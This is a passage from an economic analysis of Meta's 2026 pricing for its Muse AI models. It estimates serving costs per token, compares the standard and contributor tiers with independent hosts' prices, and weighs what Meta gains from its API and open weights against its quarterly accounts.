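Meta pays almost nothing when someone downloads Muse Spark Open, since copying a file is cheap and the user pays for inference. A price of zero is therefore barely below the avoidable cost of the download. The model was expensive to train, but keeping the weights private would recover that money only if Meta then sold more access. Whether Meta loses money by releasing the weights depends on how many users of the open model would otherwise have paid for Meta's API, and how much profit they would have brought. Muse Glimmer is slightly different because Meta trained it specifically to give it away, so training it was an avoidable cost until Meta spent the money.

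Meta's standard tier looks most like an ordinary product, so the first condition depends on its avoidable cost. Hosts pay for computing but not for training, so if they still charge Meta's price for Muse Spark Open after a year and make money, Meta can probably cover its serving costs too. If the price turned out to be below avoidable cost, it would be a loss leader only if Meta also expected some later profit from these developers. That profit can't come from their data, because Meta doesn't train on it in this tier.

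The contributor tier's discount is at least partly a payment for customers' data. Tunguz (2026), in *The Ads Model for Prompts Vertically Integrates AI*, calculates that customers save $1.24 per million tokens by sharing their data, and concludes that the data is worth that much to Meta. He also calls the discount a "subsidy", but if the data is worth that much, the discount is a fair price for it rather than a subsidy.

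The $1.24 may also overstate what Meta gives up. Suppose Meta's avoidable cost were $0.70, as in the invented example. A customer who would never have paid the standard price costs Meta $0.70 and pays $0.10, so Meta gets the data for $0.60. Meta gives up the full $1.24 only for customers who would otherwise have bought the standard tier. This case depends on whether the data is worth more to Meta than it costs, perhaps judged by what a supplier would charge for equally useful material. Meta also says in its documentation that the contributor tier is meant to let developers build and test prototypes cheaply. If many of them later move to the standard tier, the contributor tier is also introductory pricing.

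The $20 of free credits for new accounts is closer to a free sample than a loss leader, because customers who stay go on to buy the same service. The credits are a loss leader only if Meta counts on selling those customers something else. Using the invented company's figures again, $20 of credit buys 20 million tokens, which cost $14 to serve. If one account in ten becomes a paying customer, each new customer costs the company $140. At a profit of $0.30 per million tokens, that customer has to buy about 470 million tokens before the company recovers the $140. Whether the offer makes sense therefore depends on how many accounts go on to pay and how much they buy.

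Accounting can hide the cost of such offers. The Information reports that some AI start-ups record part of their inference spending as marketing. If a company has $100 million in revenue and spends $90 million on inference, including $20 million for free users, its gross margin is 10 percent. If it records the $20 million as marketing, its gross margin becomes 30 percent, although its total spending is the same.

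Nobody pays per token to use the free Meta AI chatbot, but each answer costs Meta money. Advertisers may still cover that cost, as they do for free television. The chatbot covers its cost if its users bring in enough extra revenue from advertising, shopping or subscriptions. That extra revenue could be negative, because someone who spends ten minutes asking the chatbot about holiday plans may spend ten minutes less looking at advertisements on Instagram.

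### The argument from a low price to a subsidy

On the day the API opened, Martin Peers of The Information wrote of Meta's "apparent intention to spend a fortune subsidizing usage". Peers' evidence was a report that Meta would charge about a quarter of what its leading rivals did. The usual argument for this conclusion has two premises:

1. Meta's price is far below its rivals' prices.
2. Meta has large profits from another business.

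The conclusion is that those profits pay for the low price.

The first premise is true of OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models, but not of every model that performs as well as Muse Spark. GPT-5.6 Luna tied with Muse Spark 1.1 in independent tests. Luna cost $6.00 per million output tokens in July, according to PitchBook (2026), compared with Meta's $4.25. But *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Luna cost less per task, at $0.21 against $0.26. OpenAI later cut Luna's price to $1.20. Siegler, who writes a newsletter about technology companies, concluded that Meta's standard tier was priced about in line with American models below flagship level.

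Even a very low price shows a loss only if it is lower than Meta's cost, and rivals' prices reveal Meta's cost only if one knows their margins. Suppose that Meta charges a quarter of a rival's price and that both have the same cost per token. Meta then breaks even if the rival's margin is exactly 75 percent:

| Rival's margin | Cost, if the rival charges $4.00 | Meta's result at $1.00 |
|---|---|---|
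| 85% | $0.60 | $0.40 profit |
| 75% | $1.00 | Breaks even |
| 33% | $2.68 | $1.68 loss |

The top figure is the margin from Anthropic's prospectus, and the bottom one is The Synthesis AI's estimate of OpenAI's gross margin in early 2026. The two figures lead to opposite conclusions about Meta. OpenAI's overall margin is probably lower than its API margin, because it also serves many people who use ChatGPT for free. The assumption of equal costs is doubtful, since Muse Spark may be smaller than the flagship models and cheaper to run.

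Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that some other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins" (Siegler, *Your AI Margin is Meta's Opportunity*). He has an interest in saying so, but the figure in Anthropic's prospectus gives the claim some support.

The second premise is certainly true. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 API pricing squeezes OpenAI and Anthropic* puts Meta's annual profit at more than $60 billion and points out that Meta doesn't need to profit from the API soon. *Meta Sparks A Price War* says that Meta "can subsidize" its models with advertising revenue. Both statements are about what Meta could afford, but Peers also inferred what Meta intended.

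Being able to afford a subsidy is a poor predictor of low prices. Google has a larger advertising business than Meta, yet it charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro than Meta did for Muse Spark. DeepSeek has no comparable advertising business and charged far less. Anthropic kept its prices high even though it could afford to sell at a loss for some time, since it had $131 billion on hand according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

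The missing premise is that Meta's price is below its avoidable cost. Cost estimates, hosts' accounts or Meta's internal figures could establish this, but Zuckerberg's stated aim of reaching as many people as possible can't, because a company with that aim might accept either a loss or a thin profit. Meta's defenders can make the opposite mistake of assuming that its price covers its cost. If Anthropic earns an 85 percent margin, someone could sell tokens for much less and still profit, but Meta's own costs could be higher than Anthropic's.

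## Whether Meta's prices cover the cost of serving the models

Meta's standard price for Muse Spark is very probably well above the cost of running the model, but the contributor price is probably below it. Meta hasn't published its serving costs, so outsiders must estimate them from the model's size, what independent hosts charge and what Meta could earn from its chips elsewhere. These estimates assume that Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta sells, is the same size as Muse Spark Open, which is plausible but unconfirmed because Meta hasn't disclosed the size of its closed models.

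### The cost of reading input

A model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter for each token. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 84 billion operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If a server achieves 40 percent of that:

Tokens per second = 0.4 × 989 trillion ÷ 84 billion ≈ 4,700

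That is about 17 million tokens an hour. If the chip costs $2 an hour, a million input tokens cost about $0.12.

Small customers pay much more than $2 an hour for an H100. Fireworks AI rents one out for $8 an hour and a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, for $13. The B200 does about 2.3 times as many operations a second, so it is cheaper per token despite the higher rent. Fireworks' rents include its software, its profit and the convenience of paying by the second. Meta buys chips in bulk and should pay far less per hour. A reasonable low estimate of Meta's cost is a quarter of Fireworks' rent, or $2 an hour for an H100 and $3.25 for a B200.

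| Chip | Input tokens per second | Cost per million at Fireworks' rent | Cost per million at a quarter of that rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4,700 | $0.47 | $0.12 |
| B200 | 10,700 | $0.34 | $0.08 |

All four costs are far below Meta's standard-tier input price of $1.25. The contributor price of $0.10 is close to the two lowest costs.

The 40 percent is an assumption, and records from the Chinese developer DeepSeek suggest that it is a little high. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) describes one day of serving two models with 37 billion active parameters. Each server had eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and received about 73,700 input tokens a second, 56 percent of which came from the cache. Processing the other 32,000 used about 30 percent of the chips' 16-bit capacity. At 30 percent, the $0.12 estimate for Muse Spark rises to $0.16.

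Newer chips may save more than the 29 percent shown in the table. Nvidia's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models* claims that hosts such as Baseten and Together AI cut cost per token by a factor of up to ten when they moved from the H100's generation to the B200's. Less precise arithmetic and faster connections between chips could explain part of the difference, but Nvidia sells the chips, and its figure is for the best case. Large gains in one part of a system can also have little effect on the whole. Meta reports that new code made individual operations in Muse Spark Open up to 3.95 times as fast, but the complete model ran only 3 percent faster on AMD's MI350 chip.

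### The cost of writing output

Because the model writes output one token at a time, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory for each token. A server with a single customer would spend most of its time reading from memory. Hosts therefore use batching, in which a server reads the parameters once to write the next token of many conversations.

A server with eight B200s has 1,440 gigabytes of memory and can read about 64 terabytes a second from it. At one byte per parameter, Muse Spark Open fills 816 gigabytes. Each conversation uses different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of them. The server also has to read the stored results of its earlier work on each conversation. The table uses an assumed size of 50 kilobytes per token for these results, since Meta hasn't published the real figure.

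| Conversations in the batch | Length of each, in tokens | Output tokens per second | Cost per million at Fireworks' rent | Cost per million at a quarter of that rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,500 | $19.07 | $4.77 |
| 256 | 5,000 | 18,600 | $1.55 | $0.39 |
| 144 | 86,200 | 6,400 | $4.50 | $1.13 |

The last row uses the average length of an agent's request on OpenRouter in October. Long conversations are expensive because fewer of them fit in memory and each takes longer to read.

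No server uses its memory perfectly, so these costs are somewhat too low for the set-up described, but a host can reduce them by compressing the parameters further or spreading the model over more chips. As a check, DeepSeek's records show that each of its servers generated about 14,800 tokens a second, with an average conversation length of about 5,000 tokens. At $2 per chip-hour, this is $0.30 per million output tokens, or about $0.34 after adjusting for Muse Spark's larger number of active parameters. That is close to the table's estimate of $0.39 for short conversations.

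DeepSeek kept its costs down partly by serving each customer slowly, at 20 to 22 tokens a second. OpenRouter's *Meta* (2026) lists a much higher typical speed, 161 tokens a second, for the contributor tier of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. To reach that speed, Meta must use smaller batches, more chips for each copy of the model, or a small model that drafts several tokens for the large one to check. Smaller batches would make Meta's output more expensive than DeepSeek's on the same chips.

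### What each tier earns after serving costs

How these costs compare with Meta's prices depends on how much of the input is cached. On the contributor tier, the list price is $0.10 per million input tokens, or $0.002 if the input is cached. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.016, so about 85 percent of their input must have been cached. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* gives a similar figure, 90 percent, for customers of Vercel's own platform.

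The table below compares an agent with a writing assistant. The agent takes in 30 tokens for each one it writes, and 85 percent of its input is cached. The writing assistant takes in three tokens for each one it writes, with no caching. The table counts cached input as free to serve.

| Per million tokens | Agent | Writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard price | $0.44 | $2.00 |
| Contributor price | $0.02 | $0.13 |
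| Estimated serving cost | $0.05 to $0.21 | $0.15 to $0.74 |
| Meta's result, standard tier | $0.23 to $0.39 profit | $1.26 to $1.85 profit |
| Meta's result, contributor tier | $0.03 to $0.19 loss | $0.02 to $0.61 loss |

In the standard tier, Meta would keep between 52 and 89 percent of what the agent's owner pays. DeepSeek reported a theoretical profit for its day of service equal to 545 percent of its costs, or 85 percent of revenue, the same as the margin in Anthropic's prospectus. DeepSeek calculated this profit as if every customer had paid the full price for R1, its more expensive model. It acknowledged that its real revenue was much lower because many people used its models for free or at a discount.

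The most important omission from the table is the cost of idle chips. Meta needs enough chips for the busiest hour and pays for them at night too. If they were busy only half the time, the high estimate for the agent would double to about $0.43, almost the standard price. If Muse Spark 1.3 were also much larger than the open model, Meta would lose money. The table leaves out staff too, but their cost depends little on the number of tokens sold. The standard price would be below the serving cost only if several pessimistic assumptions were true at once.

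Very long conversations cost Meta more to serve, but it charges no extra for them on Muse Spark, as Kharisma points out. Suppose an agent resends a million cached tokens and writes 1,000 new ones. Only about 12 conversations of that length fit on the server with eight B200s, and the new tokens cost between one and four cents to write. Meta charges 15 cents in the standard tier, nearly all of it for the cached input, and about a fifth of a cent in the contributor tier.

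### What independent hosts charge

A host that buys or rents its own chips must roughly recover its serving costs to stay in business. Its price for an open model is therefore an upper limit on what the model costs to serve. If Meta's standard price is above that limit, it covers Meta's costs. A contributor price below the limit could still cover them, because the true cost may be far below what hosts charge.

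Muse Spark Open's own prices put only a loose limit on the cost of serving the model, because all five hosts in *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* charged the same as Meta.

The hosts also price Muse Spark Open differently from other models they sell. Doubleword's *Open-weight models, wholesale prices* lists prices about a third lower for other large models when customers can wait longer for results. For Muse Spark Open, the prices are $1.25 and $4.25 however long the customer can wait. Fireworks normally adds 50 percent for processing that stays in the United States, but not for this model. These exceptions suggest that hosts' agreements with Meta influence the price, perhaps through a fee for each token sold. If hosts pay such a fee, their serving cost must be lower still.

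Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra gives a tighter limit. It has 55 billion active parameters, so it does about 31 percent more arithmetic per token than Muse Spark Open.

| Host and service | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, immediate answers | $0.60 | $0.12 | $2.40 |
| Doubleword, short wait | $0.38 | Not listed | $1.65 |
| Doubleword, long wait | $0.25 | Not listed | $1.10 |

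*Nemotron 3 Ultra, in US dollars per million tokens.*

At Fireworks' prices for Nemotron, running the agent from the earlier example would cost about $0.26 per million tokens. If Fireworks covers its costs at that price, Meta's standard price of $0.44 would cover Meta's costs even if Muse Spark were 1.7 times as expensive to serve as Nemotron. Muse Spark may well be somewhat more expensive to serve than Nemotron, because it has 816 billion total parameters to Nemotron's 550 billion, and Nvidia designed Nemotron to handle long texts cheaply.

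Muse Glimmer's price supports the low estimate for reading input. Doubleword sells Glimmer's input for $0.05 per million tokens to customers who can wait. Muse Spark does 1.4 times as much arithmetic per token, which would put its input at about $0.07. Glimmer's price also suggests that Muse Ember isn't sold at a loss. Even with the shorter wait, Doubleword charges only $0.07 for Glimmer's input and $0.24 for its output, while Meta charges $0.10 and $0.50 for Ember, which it calls its smallest model. An outsider can't estimate the cost of Muse Wonder this way because Meta hasn't released a model of similar size. At Wonder's prices, though, the agent would pay $1.39 per million tokens, so Meta would lose money only if serving Wonder cost more than six times the high estimate for Muse Spark.

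Hosts' prices are a reliable guide to the cost of serving a model only if hosts don't sell at a loss. Many of them rely on investors' money and may accept losses to win customers. Baseten and Nebius also run Muse Spark Open at four bits per parameter, which lowers their costs. If Meta runs the model at higher precision, its costs will be higher than theirs.

### What the chips could earn elsewhere

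Meta could rent its chips to other companies instead of using them to serve its models. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 29 July, Zuckerberg said the company had received many offers for its computing capacity "at a meaningful premium over what we paid". If Meta could have rented out the chips at a premium, estimates based on what it paid for them understate the API's cost.

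Zuckerberg didn't say how large the premium was, but one can work out the hourly revenue per chip on each tier. On the assumptions above, a fully busy B200 handles about 67 million tokens of agent work an hour, including cached input, which brings in about $30 in the standard tier and $1.50 in the contributor tier.

| Use of one B200 | Income per hour |
|---|---|
| Standard tier, always busy | $30 |
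| Standard tier, busy half the time | $15 |
| Renting it out at Fireworks' list price | $13 |
| Renting it out at 50 percent above an assumed cost of $3.25 | $4.90 |
| Contributor tier, always busy | $1.50 |

Serving standard customers therefore pays better than renting out the chips, as long as there are enough customers. Zuckerberg has likewise said that selling "intelligence" will have a significantly higher margin than selling computing capacity directly. He was trying to persuade investors that Meta's spending on data centres would pay off, but the prices support his claim.

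The contributor tier earns less than any likely rent for the chips. It would still make sense on otherwise idle chips, where the income mainly has to cover electricity. A B200, with its share of the server and cooling, uses roughly two kilowatts, which costs about $0.16 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An income of $1.50 an hour is about nine times that.

Meta doesn't seem to have many such chips. Zuckerberg said on the same call that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and Meta also rents capacity from other companies. The contributor tier also doesn't perform like a service that runs on spare capacity. Fireworks sells such a service for some models at a 30 percent discount, and warns customers that its speed can drop to zero. Meta's contributor tier costs over 90 percent less than its standard tier, but OpenRouter found it available 99.94 percent of the time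 over three days. Meta could probably maintain that availability with spare capacity while the tier has few users. If the tier became popular, Meta would have to give it chips that it could use more profitably elsewhere.

### Tunguz's price for customers' data

Tunguz values customers' data at $1.24 per million tokens, the difference in price between the two tiers for an agent that uses 30 input tokens for every output token. At that rate, a company using a billion tokens a day would pay an extra $454,000 a year to keep its data private.

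This calculation leaves out caching. If 85 percent of the input is cached, the gap shrinks to about $0.42 per million tokens, and the company's extra bill falls to about $153,000 a year.

The gap also overstates what Meta spends on customers who would never have paid the standard price. For them, the subsidy is the serving cost minus the price they pay. On the estimates above, that is $0.03 to $0.19 per million tokens for the agent, or 2 to 15 percent of Tunguz's figure. If Meta could have rented out the chips, the subsidy would be towards the upper end of that range.

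The price gap between the standard and contributor tiers is better evidence of how much customers value their privacy than of how much Meta would pay for their data. A company that could legally use the contributor tier but still pays the standard price must value keeping its data from Meta at more than the difference.

About 25 of every 31 tokens that the agent uses are cached input that Meta has already received. Meta therefore pays roughly $0.17 to $1.07 per million tokens of new text. Some of the new text is the output of Meta's own model, which is useful mainly when the customer's next message or a failed test shows whether the answer was right.

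The data also comes from an odd mix of customers. In one of OpenRouter's counts, the contributor tier of Muse Spark 1.2 had processed about 30 billion tokens. OpenRouter attributes 13.4 billion of them to ISEKAI ZERO, an app for adventures with fictional characters, and 11.3 billion to Hermes Agent, an open-source personal agent. Conversations with fictional characters are of little use for training a model to repair software. But even at $0.19 per million tokens, all 30 billion would have cost Meta less than $6,000. The count excludes customers who use Meta's API directly.

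Tunguz compares the price of this data with what specialised suppliers charge. At his figure of $1.24 per million tokens, a 3,000-token log costs Meta $0.0037, while suppliers charge $5 to $50 for an example of similar work that a human expert has checked. An unchecked log is much worse than a checked example, but at that price Meta would break even if one log in 1,350 were as useful as a $5 example. At the lower subsidy estimated here, far fewer would be enough. Tunguz probably overstates what Meta pays, but he may well be right that it gets training data cheaply.

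### Recovering the cost of training

The standard tier's profit on each token can help to pay for training. The number of tokens that Meta must sell to recover a given sum is:

Tokens to break even = training cost ÷ (price per token − serving cost per token)

Meta hasn't published what it spent on training Muse Spark, but the computing cost of a single successful run is fairly easy to estimate. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If Meta trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed but typical amount, the run took about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. On H100 chips running at 40 percent of capacity, that would take 5.3 million chip-hours, or about $11 million at $2 an hour and $42 million at $8.

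A single training run is a small part of the total cost. Meta also paid for failed experiments, data, further training on agent tasks and the salaries of some extremely well-paid researchers. The table below uses assumed totals and the agent's profit of $0.23 to $0.39 per million tokens.

| Sum to recover | Tokens needed | Tokens per week, if Meta recovers it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 100 to 170 trillion | 2 to 3 trillion |
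| $1 billion | 2,600 to 4,300 trillion | 49 to 84 trillion |
| $5 billion | 12,800 to 21,700 trillion | 250 to 420 trillion |

No Muse model processed more than 5.19 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the one late-October week with available rankings. At 5 trillion tokens a week, Meta could recover the cost of a single training run within a year. Recovering $1 billion at that rate would take ten to seventeen years, but Meta replaces its models after a few months. Sales through Meta's own API and Muse Code would shorten that time, but Meta hasn't published those figures. To recover $1 billion in a year, Meta would need $1.1 billion to $1.9 billion in sales to customers like the agent's owner. It makes much more profit per token from customers with less caching and more output, like the writing assistant's owner, so it would need to sell them fewer tokens.

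The API doesn't have to recover the whole sum if Meta would have trained Muse Spark for its own apps anyway. The contributor tier, however, recovers none of it in cash. At a loss of $0.03 to $0.19 per million tokens, Meta would lose $30 million to $190 million on 1,000 trillion tokens of agent work. Only the value of the data, or of customers who later move to the standard tier, could offset that loss.

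## What Meta gets in return and who pays for it

Meta's advertising business pays for nearly all of its AI work, including the models it gives away. Meta's executives openly describe one subsidy, for the consumer agent Muse, but they describe the API as a business that should earn high margins and help pay for the company's data centres.

### The accounts for the third quarter of 2026

Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September 2026. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of that, or 98 percent, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the October earnings call. Other revenue from Meta's apps came to $1.1 billion, mostly from subscriptions and businesses that pay to send WhatsApp messages. Glasses and headsets brought in the remaining $0.4 billion.

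| Billions of US dollars | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 51.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Advertising revenue | 50.1 | 59.4 | 63.1 |
| Other app revenue | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Total costs | 30.7 | 42.0 | 51.6 |
| Operating income | 20.5 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Capital spending | 19.4 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 10.6 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion in cash in the third quarter, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Meta spent $34.9 billion on servers, data centres and networks, so its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) was negative $2.1 billion.

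A $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health accounts for the whole fall in operating income since 2025. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta will pay the states over the next decade, so the charge probably had little effect on cash. The shortage of cash comes from spending on data centres.

That spending reduces Meta's cash immediately and its profit over several years. If Meta buys $10 billion of servers and expects them to last five years, its cash falls by $10 billion now and its profit falls by $2 billion in each of those years. Much of what Meta spent in 2026 will therefore reduce its profit in 2027 and later.

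Meta reports its glasses and headsets as a separate segment, which lost $4.1 billion in the quarter, but it publishes no revenue or cost figure for its models. It appears to combine the costs of training Muse, running the chatbot and serving API customers with those of running Facebook and Instagram. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the accounts whether the API makes money, or how much of the capital spending is for language models and how much is for the systems that choose posts and advertisements.

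The accounts do put a rough upper limit on the API's revenue. Other app revenue rose by about $0.1 billion from the second quarter, when Meta had no paid API, to the third. If Meta counts API sales in that category and revenue from the older products in it didn't fall, the API, Muse Code and the agent's subscriptions together brought in at most about $0.2 billion in the third quarter, allowing for rounding.

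The true figure for the API may be far lower. In late October, any one Muse model could have processed at most about five trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter. An agent on the standard tier pays $0.44 per million tokens, so that volume would bring in about $29 million a quarter. If contributor customers used all those tokens instead, Meta would lose about $12 million a quarter at the highest estimated loss of $0.19 per million. Meta's quarterly costs are $51.6 billion, so neither amount would be noticeable.

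### Who bears the cost

Advertisers supply the money, but Meta's shareholders bear most of the cost. Meta sells advertising space by auction, so it can't simply add a charge for AI to advertisers' bills. The average price of an advertisement rose 14 percent in a year, which Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, attributed mainly to better results for advertisers and a stronger economy. If Meta spent less on its models, advertisers would probably pay about the same and shareholders would have more cash.

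Meta also relies on lenders and outside investors. It had $83.7 billion of debt at the end of September, and its cash and securities had fallen from $90.3 billion to $82.4 billion in three months. In July it announced a venture with the investment company BlackRock to develop a large data centre in Texas. It is also creating a new class of shares, partly to help fund its AI spending, according to *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind* (Estrada, 2026). These shares will carry no votes, so Meta could sell them to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control, but it has announced no plan to do so.

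### What executives say about the consumer agent

On the October call, Zuckerberg acknowledged that the agent uses a lot of computing power. Eastmoney reports that he expects Meta to use that power more than ten times as efficiently within a year, and that he expects the agent to become highly profitable within several years. Until then, cash from the core business will let Meta expand the agent before making money from it, which means advertising will subsidize the agent.

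Most people will use the agent for free. Meta plans to take a commission from merchants when the agent makes a purchase, and to sell subscriptions that include more computing or stronger models. As an invented example, suppose serving one person costs Meta $10 a month and merchants pay a 3 percent commission. A $200 purchase then earns Meta $6, so a person would have to make 20 such purchases a year to cover the cost. If the agent became ten times as efficient, two purchases would be enough. But if it also did three times as much work for each person, Meta would need six.

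In the longer term, Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). The apps already bring in several hundred dollars a year per American user. To earn $300 a year per user from a 3 percent commission, Meta would need each user to buy $10,000 worth of goods and travel through the agent annually. A $20 monthly subscription would bring in $240 a year, but Meta expects most people not to subscribe.

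If commissions and subscriptions eventually cover the agent's costs, its free tier is introductory pricing, with merchants subsidizing consumers. The agent could also become a loss leader for advertising. People will be able to connect it to Meta's apps to personalize the posts and advertisements they see, and better-matched advertisements earn Meta more. The API has no such direct link to the advertising business.

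### What executives say about the API

Zuckerberg and Li expect the API and other services for companies to make money themselves. On Meta's July call, Li said the API had launched "at a competitive price" and listed it as an additional source of revenue. She also said that services for companies, including the API, would help fund Meta's data centres. If so, API customers would be subsidising Meta's other work.

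In October, Zuckerberg argued that training is a large fixed cost and that a company with a leading model should therefore sell as much high-margin inference as it can. That is his reason for creating the Meta Enterprise Platform, which is meant to combine Meta's models with agents and other software for tasks such as programming, sales and customer service. Estrada reports that Meta plans to charge through subscriptions, API fees and paid messages.

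Based on the estimates in the previous section, Zuckerberg's argument holds for the standard tier but probably not for the contributor tier, where more sales mean a larger cash loss. Neither executive has disclosed a margin for any model, and both want investors to accept very high spending.

According to Estrada, Li told analysts that the opportunity would "develop over multiple years" and that Meta would invest more as customers showed demand. Waiting for demand would make more sense if Meta were using low prices to enter the market than if it planned to lose money on corporate customers indefinitely.

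The API also competes with Meta's other products for computing capacity. In July, Zuckerberg said he expected many business products to work like advertising, with companies paying only when Meta achieves a result for them. Meta could then auction its computing capacity to the most valuable uses. If Meta earned more from using a chip to close sales on WhatsApp than to answer API requests, it would have a reason to raise the API price or serve fewer API customers, even if the API covered its costs.

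### From the 2024 letter to a paid API

Zuckerberg had described Meta's business differently two years earlier. In July 2024, on the day Meta released its 405-billion-parameter Llama model, he published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so releasing Llama didn't undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed developer's.

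This argument no longer applies to Meta, because it now sells access to its models. A company that rents Muse Spark Open from a host might otherwise have paid Meta for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta now keeps its best models closed, as the letter's reasoning suggests it should.

Zuckerberg denied on the July call that open models take away from the API. He said somebody still has to run them, and companies with enough computing capacity to do it efficiently have an advantage. This is true of the market as a whole, but Meta earns money from running the models only if customers use its machines, and the hosts it named for Muse Spark Open are other companies.

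Zuckerberg said that releasing a model openly takes extra work because outsiders use it for many purposes, so it has to be more well-rounded. A closed model can be weak in areas where its maker doesn't need it. He gave this as a reason for postponing open releases while the new laboratory concentrated on building the most capable models it could. Meta therefore needs some return on its open models, even though downloads cost it almost nothing.

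### Making a complement cheap

The best-known theory of why companies give software away comes from the programmer Joel Spolsky, who wrote in *Strategy Letter V* (2002) that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". A complement is something people use with a product, such as petrol with a car. Commoditising it means making it cheap and available from many sellers. People then have more money left for the product and want more of it.

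Meta mainly sells advertising space, and AI models complement that product. They make it cheaper to produce advertisements and the posts and videos that appear beside them. In July, Zuckerberg said 9 million small businesses used at least one of Meta's AI tools for making advertisements. Cheaper production could bring in advertisers who couldn't previously afford to make a good video.

But those businesses use tools inside Meta's own products, and Meta could offer those tools without publishing weights or selling tokens to programmers. Free models also help Meta's competitors, because a video made cheaply with Muse Spark Open can run on YouTube or TikTok as easily as on Instagram. Under this theory, Meta therefore has a good reason to build cheap models for advertisers and a weaker reason to give models to everyone.

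Paid messaging is a more convincing case. Businesses pay Meta to send messages on WhatsApp, and an agent that answers customers at any hour can make those messages more useful. Li told analysts in July that Movida, a Brazilian car rental company that uses such an agent, had 44 percent more daily bookings through WhatsApp over one month than in the same period a year earlier. The agent handled 85 percent of conversations without a person. Some of the growth might have happened anyway, since Meta compared two years and gave no figures for a similar company without an agent. Still, the connection between the cheap agent and the profitable messaging business is clear, and it doesn't depend on open weights.

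Free models could also make computing capacity more valuable. Suppose a customer will pay up to $10 for a job that needs a model and computing. If a closed developer charges $6 for its model, the customer will pay at most $4 for computing. If the model is free, the owner of scarce chips could charge up to $10. Meta has plenty of chips and is considering selling computing directly, so open models could become profitable for it.

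However, Meta also buys large amounts of computing. In July and October, Li named outside cloud services among the reasons for its rising costs. If free models increase the demand for chips, Meta earns more on the capacity it sells but pays more for the capacity it rents and for new servers. As long as Meta buys far more computing than it sells, it probably loses more than it gains from this.

### Improvements from outsiders

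Outsiders can make an open model cheaper to run and find faults in it. Zuckerberg said in July that releasing models gets developers "invested in our infrastructure stack" and leads them to contribute improvements. In the 2024 letter, he compared this with the Open Compute Project, through which Meta shares its designs for servers and data centres. He said Meta had saved billions of dollars because suppliers adopted those designs as a standard.

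Even small improvements are worth a lot to a company of Meta's size. Its capital spending for 2026 will be between $135 billion and $145 billion. At that rate, an outside programmer's idea that let Meta do the same work with 1 percent fewer machines could save it more than $1 billion a year.

A model is harder to improve collectively than a server design or an ordinary program, though. Someone who finds a bug in open-source software can send the project a fix, but fine-tuning Muse Spark Open produces a different set of weights, which Meta can't easily merge into a new model it trains from scratch. Meta can learn from developers' methods and data if they publish them, but many companies keep both private.

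Outsiders have contributed more clearly to the software that runs models. Llama's popularity encouraged programmers to build llama.cpp for running models on ordinary computers, but developers soon used it for Qwen and other rivals. Meta can also use improvements that programmers make for a Chinese model, whether or not Meta releases its own models. It gains most when outsiders work on the design it uses, which gives it a reason to release models similar to the closed ones it sells.

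### Independence from rivals

Zuckerberg wants Meta to control the technology its products depend on. In the 2024 letter, he complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for the iPhone, and said he didn't want a similar relationship with a closed AI company. Such a supplier could raise prices, withdraw a feature or favour its own products.

An analyst on the July 2026 call asked why Meta couldn't simply use other companies' open models. Zuckerberg replied that they were weaker than the best closed ones, and that Meta couldn't be sure other companies would keep releasing them. He also mentioned the political debate about open models. Meta would face difficulties if it built its main products on a Chinese model that the American government later restricted.

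Meta already depends partly on AI tokens that it buys from other companies. In July and again in October, Li named their cost as one reason for higher expenses. Zuckerberg said that Meta builds coding tools partly because it needs them itself. Each request that Meta's engineers send to Muse Code instead of a competitor's product saves Meta money. The cost of outside tokens was still rising in the third quarter, after Muse Code's release, so the tool hadn't yet replaced most of what Meta buys.

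Meta's own models can also improve its advertising and recommendations. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) reports that Muse models lowered the cost of processing content in offline evaluations, which test a system without live users. Zuckerberg said in October that Meta had started testing whether Muse Wonder could on its own improve the recommendation and advertising systems.

The potential return is large, since a 1 percent increase in advertising revenue is worth about $630 million a quarter. To earn the same amount from agents on the standard tier, at an estimated profit of $0.23 to $0.39 per million tokens, Meta would have to sell between 1,600 and 2,700 trillion tokens a quarter. The lower figure is about 25 times the quarterly total at a rate of five trillion tokens a week.

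However, this return comes from building good models, so Meta would get it even if it kept them all private. It helps explain why Meta can spread its training costs over several businesses, but it can't explain a low API price. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that openness was still necessary because a model used by only one company wouldn't attract the tools and services it needs to keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic have built strong models and a large supply of compatible tools without releasing their best weights, which counts against his argument.

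### Training data

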